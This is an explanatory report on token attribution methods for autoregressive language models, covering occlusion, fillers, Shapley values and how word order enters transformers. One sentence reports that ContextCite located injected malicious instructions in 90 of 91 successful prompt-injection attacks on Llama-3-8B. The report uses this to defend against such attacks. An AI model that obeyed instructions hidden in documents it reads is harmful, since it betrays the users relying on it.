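# Order-sensitive attribution methods for autoregressive language models

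## What is being scored when a language model's output is attributed to tokens?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes in and produces. The usual display is the text with the influential tokens shaded. An engineer might use the scores to find out whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document, and a safety researcher might use them to find the words in a prompt that set off a harmful reply.

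Researchers built the best-known attribution methods for inputs whose features have no order. Swapping the age and income columns in a loan application doesn't change the application, but swapping words in a sentence can change its meaning. "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors" contain the same words but report different events. In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) object that earlier work with Shapley values, one of these methods, treated sequences like tables and gave no credit to order. Judging that objection requires understanding what number an attribution method explains and how word order affects it.

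### One token at a time

Most current language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. Given a prompt $x$, the probability that such a model assigns to a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

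The part of the reply before token $t$ is written $y_{<t}$, so the factor for token $t$ is $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The formula is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. For each factor, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token per step. Methods designed for classifiers carried over easily because, for a fixed step and candidate token, a language model looks like any other classifier, with a very large number of classes and its own earlier output (the generated prefix) as part of the input.

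An attribution method also needs a target score, the single number it explains. This could be the chosen token's logit, its probability, or its log-probability, and the choice changes the result. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients (described below) to OLMoE-1B-7B with each of the three scores, using 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset as prompts. It then compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

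Attributions for the logit and the log-probability differ partly because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. A prompt token that raises every candidate's logit equally therefore gets credit if the target score is the logit and none if it is the log-probability. Agreement between probability and log-probability is also low, even though they always put the candidate outputs in the same order. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity over a series of intermediate inputs, and using probability as the target weights each input by the chosen token's probability there. Different inputs then dominate the sum, so different prompt tokens get the highest scores.

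A comparison between two candidate outputs is often easier to interpret than a score for one. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked several models to choose between a cheap, slow flight A and an expensive, fast flight B. The target score was the log-odds of answering "A":

$$\log \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})}.$$

The score is positive when "A" is the more likely answer, negative when "B" is, and zero at a tie. Since the model's probabilities are a fixed function of the exact token sequence, the score changes with details that no human reader would notice. Four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's model Muse Glimmer assigned to the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Five blank lines lowered it from 0.915 to 0.593 in Google's Gemma 4 12B. In Mohammadi's analysis of Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the two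 prices and two travel times together received only 11.2% of the credit, and the most influential piece of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B.

Mohammadi also tried other scales on a third model, Qwen 3.8 27B. The median share of credit that went to prices and travel times was 19.1%. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when Mohammadi changed the target score to a probability or its logarithm, or changed the stand-in for absent words. That is steadier than Nguyen's rankings would suggest. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models and methods, but a share pooled over many tokens could plausibly stay stable even when a change of scale reorders the individual tokens.

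The target can also be longer than one token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) defines it as the summed log-probability of a fixed span of the reply,

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions in the span. The span may be a single answer or a whole response with all its reasoning. The reply's tokens stay as they are while the prompt changes, so $F$ measures how strongly an altered prompt would still have supported the same words. It does not measure what the model would have written instead.

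### How word order gets into the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and update these vectors through a stack of layers. Information passes between tokens in the attention layers, where each token yields a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much weight the first token gives the second, and the first token's new representation includes the weighted sum of the values. This procedure doesn't depend on token order, so shuffling the tokens changes where each token's output appears but not the output itself.

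In autoregressive models, the causal mask breaks this symmetry. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the mask as setting the softmax input to minus infinity wherever a token would attend to a later one, which makes that attention weight zero. The output at position $i$ then depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to $i$, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states in a formal proposition. This remains true when more layers are stacked. Replacing one token generally changes its own representation and every later one, but cannot change any earlier one.

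Companies that sell access to language models rely on this. OpenAI stores the keys and values of a prompt it has processed and reuses them for the next request, at a discount of up to 95%, if the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. When a token changes, the stored keys and values before it can still be reused, but those from that token onward cannot. OpenAI's documentation therefore advises developers to put timestamps and other changing details at the end of the prompt.

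The causal mask complicates attribution because an early token can affect the prediction both directly and through every token after it. The model predicts the next token from the representation at the last position, the only one that can depend on the whole text. Replacing the first of ten tokens may change all ten representations, whereas replacing the tenth changes only its own. The effect of replacing the first token on the target score therefore includes its effect on the other nine representations.

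The mask alone is enough to make word order matter. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that masked attention is not permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling the inputs can change the output values as well as their order. In "not good", the representation of "good" can draw on "not", which comes before it. In "good not", it cannot, so only the representations at "not" or later can combine the two words.

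Most models also have a position encoding, a mechanism that tells the transformer where each token stands. The older kind is a table of learned vectors, one per position, which the model adds to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input). Raschka, whose website explains the architecture of language models, writes it for OpenAI's GPT-2 as

$$h_t = E(x_t) + P_t,$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $P_t$ is the vector for that position. The small version of GPT-2 has 1,024 such vectors. Moving a word to another slot changes the vector that enters the first layer, and from there position and meaning travel together in one sum.

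Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, leaves the embeddings alone and acts inside attention. In two dimensions it is simple to picture. The model turns the query of the token at position $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and the key of the token at position $n$ by $n\theta$. The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so turning both by the same amount would change nothing, and only the difference between $m$ and $n$ has any effect. Real queries and keys have many dimensions. The model splits them into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed, some fast enough to separate neighbouring tokens and some slow enough to register long distances. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the result is

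$$(R_m q)^{\mathsf T}(R_n k) = q^{\mathsf T} R_{n-m}\, k.$$

With rotary encoding, a token's position thus enters the attention score through its offset from other tokens. Deleting a token from the middle of a text moves every later token one position closer to every earlier one, which is one reason to replace the token with a placeholder instead when testing its importance. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) lists the LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families among the models that use rotary encoding.

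Position encoding is no longer universal, however. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that autoregressive models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained without any encoding, still developed internal representations from which one could estimate each token's absolute position. They predicted text only slightly worse than models with an encoding. Masked language models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, did not learn position this way, and the paper conjectures that the causal mask makes the difference. This seems plausible, since the mask lets the first token attend only to itself and the hundredth to a hundred tokens.

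Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no position encoding in any layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier model near the frontier without one. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, offer an explanation of how models of this general type can still represent relative position. These models combine ordinary attention layers, which cover the whole preceding text, with local layers that favour recent tokens. In the simplest case, a local layer averages over the last 64 tokens. Neighbouring positions then share 63 of the 64 terms in their averages and positions further apart share fewer, so the similarity between two representations becomes a measure of distance that later layers can use. An average over the whole preceding text is much less informative,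 because at position 1,000 it shares 99% of its terms with the average ten positions earlier. Dawes and colleagues trained models of 120 and 350 million parameters and found the predicted pattern, which grew stronger during training.

Word order can affect an autoregressive model through its position encoding, its causal mask, or the design of its layers. Only the position encoding is a separate component to which an attribution method could assign credit.

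### A two-slot example

Attribution methods work by comparing the target score on the real text with the target score on altered versions of it. A value function makes the comparison precise. For any subset $S$ of the tokens, $v(S)$ is the target score when only the tokens in $S$ are present and an uninformative baseline, such as a mask, fills the slots of the others. (There are several ways to fill a slot, and they do not give the same scores.)

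Occlusion removes one token from the full text and scores it by the resulting drop in the target score. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, adds tokens to the baseline one at a time and assigns each token the change it makes to the target score, averaged over all possible orders. Integrated gradients moves the token embeddings in a straight line from the baseline to their real values and adds up how sensitive the target score is to each token along the way.

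In theory, the last two methods satisfy completeness, meaning the token scores sum to the target score on the real text minus the target score on the baseline. Occlusion doesn't guarantee this, and its scores can differ sharply from Shapley values. In Mohammadi's flight question, removing a single price or travel time from the complete prompt changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over versions of the prompt with few other words, where a price means little on its own.

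This report compares these methods and their successors using an invented example with made-up numbers. A review has two slots for words. The target score is the log-odds that the model's next sentence is favourable, so 0 means that a favourable and an unfavourable sentence are equally likely.

| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Target score | Probability of a favourable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 0 | 50% |
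| not | masked | −1 | 27% |
| masked | not | −1 | 27% |
| good | masked | +2 | 88% |
| masked | good | +2 | 88% |
| not | good | −2 | 12% |
| good | not | +1 | 73% |

The last two rows contain the same two words, but their scores differ by 3. Swapping their order raises the probability of a favourable sentence from 12% to 73%.

When each word stands alone, "good" scores +2 and "not" scores −1, regardless of position. These scores add up to +1, which is the score of "good not", but "not good" scores −2, which is 3 less than the sum. An interaction occurs when the combined effect of several tokens differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here the two words interact only when "not" comes first, so the effect of order can't be found in either word by itself.

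Real models do not always behave like this. Lu and Datta tested a classifier built on BERT, a masked language model, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It relied on which words occurred and hardly at all on their order, so it accepted a sentence saying that the doctors visited the lawyers as proof that the lawyers visited the doctors. In other cases, order does affect the prediction. In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay from a sequence of tests and medications. For one patient, the model predicted a stay of less than three days, but reordering the same entries often raised the prediction to three days or more.

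### Text order and reveal order

The Shapley value averages over every possible ordering of the tokens, but it does not rearrange the words or take word order into account. The mention of orders in its definition has caused a good deal of confusion on both points.

Order can mean text order, which is the order in which tokens appear in the text, or reveal order, which is the order in which the method uncovers them, starting from a fully masked input. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the standard picture from game theory, in which players join a game one by one and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the total. When the players are words, a word joins by appearing in its original position in the text. In Mohammadi's version, a placeholder stands in for each word of the prompt until its turn comes. If the price in "costs $200" joins before the verb, the model receives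 a placeholder followed by "$200".

The words in "not good" can be revealed in two orders. If "not" is revealed first, the target score goes from 0 to −1 and then to −2, so each word gets −1. If "good" is revealed first, in slot 2, the score rises to +2 and then falls to −2 when "not" appears in slot 1, so "good" gets +2 and "not" gets −4. Credits are averaged because they vary so much with the reveal order. But both orders end with "not good" and neither passes through "good not", so neither calculation uses the +1 in the bottom row of the table.

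Reveal order and word order are easy to confuse because mathematicians write both as permutations. A text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible reveal orders and, if all its tokens differ, the same number of possible rearrangements. In *TextGenSHAP* (2023), a Shapley method for long documents, the permutation $\pi$ only determines which tokens are already present when token $i$ is added. *PE* (2024), which applies Shapley values to the words of a sentence, states that averaging over all orderings "removes the dependence on ordering". This is true of reveal order but would be false of word order, because every term in the average is computed from the words in their original arrangement.

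The value function cannot distinguish between different orderings of the same tokens, because its argument is a set, which has no order. For the text "not good", the four subsets have values 0, −1, +2 and −2. Including the score of "good not" requires a function that also takes the arrangement of the text as an argument. Hill and colleagues define such a function, $\tilde{\omega}(S, \sigma)$, where $S$ is the set of tokens present and the permutation $\sigma$ actually moves the tokens to new positions. When $\sigma$ leaves every token in place, the function reduces to the ordinary value function. From this, they argue that existing attribution methods all assume a fixed order, and that each score mixes the effect of a word with the effect of its position.

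## What does removing a token do to the rest of the text?

With $N$ for the set of all tokens, the score that occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, gives to token $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The invented review "not good" has a target score of −2. Without "not" the score is +2, so occlusion gives "not" an attribution of −2 − 2 = −4. Without "good" the score is −1, so "good" gets −2 − (−1) = −1. The attributions add up to −5, although the target score is only 2 below that of the fully masked review. The extra −3 comes from the interaction between the words, which occlusion counts in full for both because removing either word removes the interaction.

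In "good not", occlusion gives "good" +2 and "not" −1, which add up to the correct total of +1. So swapping the words changes the sign of the score for "good". Occlusion responds to word order, but a reader can't tell from the score that order was the reason.

Both calculations assume that removing a word leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A language model has no input that means "nothing here", so a programmer has to either close the gap or fill it.

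### Deleting the token or keeping its place

Suppose the text is "The film was not good" and the word to remove is "not".

| Way of removing "not" | What the model receives | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was good | each moves forward by one |
| Placeholder | The film was (placeholder) good | unchanged |
| Zeroed embedding | The film was (zero vector) good | unchanged |
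| Blocked attention | The film was not good, with "not" hidden from the other tokens | unchanged |
| Replacement by a plausible word | The film was very good | unchanged if the new word has as many tokens |
| Averaging | every token in the vocabulary in that slot, weighted by how well it fits | unchanged |

Deletion leaves fluent English here, but with the opposite meaning. Deleting "good" instead would leave the incomplete "The film was not". Either way, the later tokens move closer to the earlier ones. The shift is small for one token, but deleting a 200-token paragraph moves a question at the end of the prompt 200 positions closer to the start. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion for this reason, and because the shortened string would have to be tokenized again, which can split the neighbouring words differently. A change in length may matter even when no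 information is lost, as with the blank lines that shifted Gemma's answer to Mohammadi's flight question.

Replacing a token with a placeholder, rather than deleting it, keeps its position filled. The obvious candidate is the padding token, which software uses to make texts the same length. The software normally hides padding from attention, so the model has little or no training on visible padding. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which scores tokens using the model's derivatives, tried visible padding as a filler. The paper rejects the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text because they can act as attention sinks, drawing a large share of attention whatever the text is about. In the Qwen models, however, the padding token is also the end-of-text token, so the filler used there was one of the tokens the paper rejects.

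Setting a token's embedding to zero doesn't fully remove its effect on the rest of the text. In a LLaMA-style model, whose layers have no bias terms, a zero vector produces a zero key, so its dot product with every query is zero. The softmax turns that zero into a positive weight, so the zeroed position still receives a share of each later token's attention while contributing nothing. Its own query is also zero, so it attends equally to every token up to that point. After the first attention layer, the position therefore holds an average of the text before it, which later layers can use like any other representation.

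Blocking attention avoids this. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* changes the attention mask so that no other token can attend to the removed one. This redistributes the removed token's share of attention among the remaining tokens. The block has to cover the rest of the prompt as well as the reply. If it applied only to newly generated tokens, removing "not" from "not good" would still leave information from "not" in the representation of "good", which the new tokens can attend to.

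### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything the model was trained on. The model still produces a target score for it, but it wasn't trained to make that score meaningful. If the score drops after a word is removed, the cause may be the loss of that word or that the remaining text is unusual.

Masked language models handle removed tokens better, because training teaches them that the mask token marks a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this in a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens throughout a text. Autoregressive models usually have no such token, and the paper notes that they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. One could fine-tune a model on texts with gaps, but Zhao and Shan (2024) object in *ReAGent* that the scores might then describe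 the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

Most current language models thus have no neutral baseline, and a token's occlusion score is always relative to whatever replaced it. The main choice is whether the replacement depends on the rest of the text. Independent filling inserts a mask, a zero vector or a random word regardless of the neighbouring words. A random word might turn "The doctors visited the lawyers" into "The doctors seventeen the lawyers". Conditional filling draws a word that fits, such as "sued" or "met", so the text stays natural.

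Conditional filling keeps the text natural, but it can restore the information that removal was meant to take out. In "once upon a time", hardly anything but "upon" fits the second slot, so conditional filling restores it and the score is about zero. Conditional filling measures what a word adds to the words around it, while independent filling measures how the model performs without the word. Both measures are reasonable, but mistaking one for the other is misleading. When there are several gaps, words that fit separately may not fit together. For example, filling the two words of "New York" separately could produce "Los York".

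ReAGent is a conditional method for autoregressive models. It starts with random scores for the prompt tokens and then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa, a masked language model.
2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens if the probability fell, and lower the scores of the others. If the probability rose, do the reverse.

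The loop stops when the method can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still keep the target among the model's three most likely next tokens. The method needs access only to the model's output probabilities. Zhao and Shan tested it on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, also do without the probabilities. They swap a token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, sample many replies to the original and altered prompts, and test whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on the name of the person asking. Swapping in close neighbours suits that kind of audit, but it could miss an important word whose neighbours all mean much the same, since the replies would hardly change.

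Zhao and Shan tested how much the choice of filler matters by running ReAGent with two alternatives to RoBERTa: random words, and random words of the same part of speech. The loop stopped after an average of 108 to 364 rounds with RoBERTa, depending on the model, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. One of their two measures of faithfulness weakens the tokens in proportion to their scores and records how far the model's predictions move. On this measure, random words did better than RoBERTa on all six models, although Zhao and Shan describe the alternatives as performing poorly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, random words scored 8.2 and RoBERTa 5.1, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is no better than random scores. Speed is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to use RoBERTa. However, the test weakens tokens by zeroing parts of their embeddings, so it may favour scores that also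 come from unnatural text.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found a clearer advantage for natural replacements. It compared attribution methods using counterfactual generators, which are models that rewrite a text while keeping it similar to the language model's training data. Results were consistent across generators but not across other ways of replacing tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* gives less reason to worry about crude fillers. When it used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, a version of its own method still came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

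These experiments compare one replacement with another, so none isolates the effect of shifting positions. That would require comparing deleting a token with replacing it in the same model. Two of the experiments also rank attribution methods, and such a ranking can stay the same even when the scores of individual tokens change a lot.

### Averaging over every possible token

Conditional filling doesn't need a second model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, derive the fillers from the next-token probabilities of the model under study. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the score of prompt token $i$ is

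$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} B_i(w)\, p(y \mid x_{i \leftarrow w})},$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in slot $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight $B_i(w)$ is the probability of finding $w$ in that slot, given the text on both sides. An autoregressive model only gives probabilities based on what came before, but Bayes' rule supplies the rest:

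$$B_i(w) = \frac{p(w \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, w')}.$$

The first factor is how likely $w$ is after the text before the gap. The second is how likely the text after the gap is once $w$ is in place. In "The film was ___ good", "directed" is likely after "The film was" but makes "good" unlikely, while "very" and "not" score high on both factors.

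Suppose "very" and "not" are the only words that fit, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the reply "I left early" has probability 0.10 after "not good" and 0.01 after "very good". The denominator is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, and the score of "not" is log(0.10 / 0.028), or about 1.27. A positive score means that the actual token made the reply more likely than the average filler would have.

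The formula also limits how high the score can be. The sum includes the actual token, so the denominator is at least $B_i(x_i)\, p(y \mid x)$, and $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log B_i(x_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% certain, that token can score at most 0.11, however heavily the model relied on it. This fits Shilpika and colleagues' observation that, in most of their models, tokens with scores near zero tended to be those with few plausible alternatives.

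Negative scores mark tokens that made the reply less likely than the alternatives would have. One prompt introduced a text about the Cassini space probe with the word "Passage", which is split into the tokens "Pass" and "age" for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The token "age" had a negative score, and "entence" was a likelier token in its place. When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the muddled reply became coherent and gave the correct year. Changing it to the non-word "Passentence" worked just as well.

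The method keeps every token in its position and the text as natural as the model's own probabilities allow, but it takes a lot of computation. The model must run once per vocabulary entry for each prompt token, so a 40-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries requires two million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable fillers, but they have not yet tried this. Their evidence is also limited, as they tested eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. They compared their method with five others, including occlusion and ReAGent, on six of the models and report that it was usually the best or close to it.

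### Removing sentences instead of words

Many applications don't need a score for every word. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding the parts of a document that led a model to make a particular statement. It deletes whole sentences and joins up the rest. The result often reads like a shorter document, so the model receives something close to ordinary text.

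ContextCite creates random versions of the document, each with about half the sentences, and measures how likely the original statement is under each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sentences are present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, would have needed 98. Fewer versions are enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

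In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite using 32 versions of the context matched or beat leave-one-out. It also gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B that hid malicious instructions in a document.

Deleting a sentence still shifts the positions of the tokens after it, and by more than deleting a word does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders as an alternative but chose deletion. Deleting a sentence can also make later ones ambiguous. One of their test documents introduces the musician Steven Wilson by name and then refers to him as "he". Without the first sentence, a reader might think "he" is someone else.

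The method can also score single words, but those scores were worse at predicting what happens when words are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a statement can depend on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The second possible reason is the "not good" problem again, since a linear model adds up separate weights and has no term for a combination. Scoring whole sentences reduces the problem by keeping "not" and "good" together, but it cannot show what their order contributed.

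Other work reduces the computation needed for this kind of attribution. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use results from removal experiments to learn which attention heads indicate influence. Their scores perform about as well as those from many removals, with much less computation. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) choose each subset of the document based on earlier results, which saves up to 30% of the model runs. Both methods learn from what happens when text is missing, so they inherit any distortion that the removal causes.

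*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that scores sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, using a grammatical analysis to keep phrases together. It replaces removed text with a mask or with text from a language model. One version alters only a few units at a time, which keeps the text close to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The paper compares this version with plain leave-one-out by removing the top-ranked text and measuring how much the output changes. The linear version was ahead by 21.3 to 18.4 on a set of news summaries from Flan-UL2, and by 61.2 to 59.9 on question answering with Flan-T5-Large.

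All the models in that study have an encoder that reads the input in both directions. One of them, DistilBart, is derived from a model trained to restore masked text. Masks may not work as well in a purely autoregressive model.

### When the text repeats itself

Occlusion can miss a fact's influence when a text states the fact twice. Suppose a note says in both its first and last lines that a meeting is on Tuesday. When asked for the day, the model assigns "Tuesday" a log-probability of −0.1 if at least one mention is present and −3.1 if neither is. Removing either mention alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although removing both would lower the log-probability by 3.

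The cause is again an interaction. Each mention is worth 3 on its own, but the two together are also worth only 3, so the interaction is −3 and cancels the separate effect of the mention that occlusion removes. The Shapley value gives each mention 1.5 because it also tests each one with the other absent. Better fillers would not help, and conditional filling may even make the problem worse, since a model given one "Tuesday" is likely to put the other one back.

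In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured a similar effect in longer texts. They gave models 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first gave, by itself, 57% of the accuracy gained from having all six. Removing just that passage lost only 7% of the gain, which suggests that the other five contained much of the same information. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, gave almost the same figures. For ContextCite on LLaMA 3 8B, however, both figures were 38%.

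The second copy of a fact can also be in the model itself. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the collection that supplied three of the six passages, then scored the passages again. The rankings before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the four methods they tested base their scores on the probability of the reply, and those scores generally fell afterward.

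A low score correctly indicates that the reply would have been much the same without the passage. But it is misleading as a guide to which passages support the reply, because a passage can be good evidence for something the model had already learned. The scores don't distinguish such a passage from an irrelevant one. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to sort the passages into those from the fine-tuning data and those that were new to the model, the best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

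## Do Shapley values take word order into account?

Written as a formula, the Shapley value of token $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square brackets contain the change in the target score when token $i$ joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all reveal orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. In a two-word text there are only two subsets to consider for each word, the empty one and the other word, and each has a weight of one half. For the invented review, this gives:

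| Text | Word | Change when added to the empty text | Change when added to the other word | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | not | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| not good | good | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| good not | good | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| good not | not | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both pairs of scores add up to the right total, −2 for "not good" and +1 for "good not". Going from "good not" to "not good" lowers each word's score by 1.5, half of the −3 interaction that appears when "not" comes first. So Shapley values depend on word order because the model's output does. But they include no separate score for order, and its effect is split between the two words' scores.

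The Shapley values for a single text can't show whether word order mattered. A model that ignores order could assign −2 to both "not good" and "good not" and score single words as before. Its Shapley values for "not good" would again be −2.5 and +0.5, because the calculation never uses the reversed text. Lu and Datta's BERT classifier, which hardly used word order, is a real model of roughly this kind.

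### What the axioms require of tokens

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four axioms, including completeness and symmetry. Symmetry requires that two tokens get equal scores if adding either one to any subset of the others has the same effect. Two occurrences of the same word can therefore get different scores if they affect the model's output differently. Symmetry is also why "not" and "good" share their interaction equally. Under this axiom, a token gets no extra credit for coming first in the text, which is why some order-sensitive methods drop it.

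The null-player (or dummy) axiom gives a score of zero to any token that never changes the target score, whichever other tokens are present. Few tokens in a real prompt meet this condition exactly, since even blank lines shifted Gemma's answer to Mohammadi's flight question. Linearity requires that when two target scores are added together, each token's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the two. The log-probability of a fixed reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a prompt token's score for the whole reply is the sum of its scores for each reply token. This doesn't work for the reply's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

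The Shapley axioms do not determine the value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats the meaning of an absent feature as a separate choice. Two researchers can compute exact Shapley values for the same prompt and get different results because one deleted the absent words and the other masked them.

The +0.5 for "good" is an average over subsets of the text, with every word kept in its own slot. Alone in slot 2, "good" raises the log-odds of a favourable sentence by 2, and after "not" it lowers them by 1, so adding it raises them by 0.5 on average over the two reveal orders. This average does not mean that "good" itself had a mildly favourable effect on this review, because the word does not change the log-odds by 0.5 in either case.

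*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a real film review to explain why the average is still worth computing. The review reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scoring "heartwarming" by itself would ignore the "not" before it, whereas the Shapley value includes subsets with both words. But it also includes subsets without "not", where "heartwarming" presumably counts as praise.

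### Interactions between pairs of words

In a longer text, three or more tokens can also have a joint effect that no smaller group of them accounts for. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the tokens involved. A token's score is therefore its effect alone, plus half of each pair effect it takes part in, a third of each triple effect, and so on. A text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, each with a possible effect, and the Shapley value reduces these effects to 20 scores.

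Interaction indices keep some of these effects apart. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives "not good" three numbers: −1 for "not", +2 for "good" and −3 for the pair. In a longer text, the number for tokens $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average, over subsets $S$ of the remaining tokens, of

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The interaction is more informative, but it doesn't specifically measure the effect of order. The two mentions of "Tuesday" in the meeting note also had an interaction of −3, but that was caused by repetition, and swapping them would have changed nothing. To find out whether an interaction depends on order, one has to recompute it for the rearranged text.

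*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured pair interactions in the autoregressive model GPT-2 and the masked model BERT, using Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens. Because a language model outputs a vector of probabilities, the paper computed the interaction for each entry, then divided the norm of the resulting vector by the norm of the output vector for the intact text. This discards the sign, so the measure doesn't distinguish an interaction like that of "not good" from one in which two words reinforce each other.

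Interactions weakened as the two words got further apart and as the pair got further from the token to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text more like an unordered bag of words. They then compared pairs at equal distances to see whether grammar made a difference. They measured syntactic distance as the number of links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar, where an adjective, for example, is one link from its noun. In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted more at every combination of distances where the result was statistically significant. In BERT, they interacted more in some cases and less in others.

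The paper calls the GPT-2 correlation strong, but the values lie between −0.05 and −0.09, so syntactic distance is a very weak predictor of how much any given pair interacts. The comparison between models is also not robust. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), used texts of up to 50 tokens and found the opposite, with a strong correlation in BERT but not in GPT-2.

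The results on idioms are easier to believe. Words in a fixed expression such as "close call", whose meaning doesn't follow from its parts, interacted more than words in an ordinary phrase such as "near miss", and both interacted more than the average pair. (In the earlier version, GPT-2 showed the effect of such expressions only at longer distances.)

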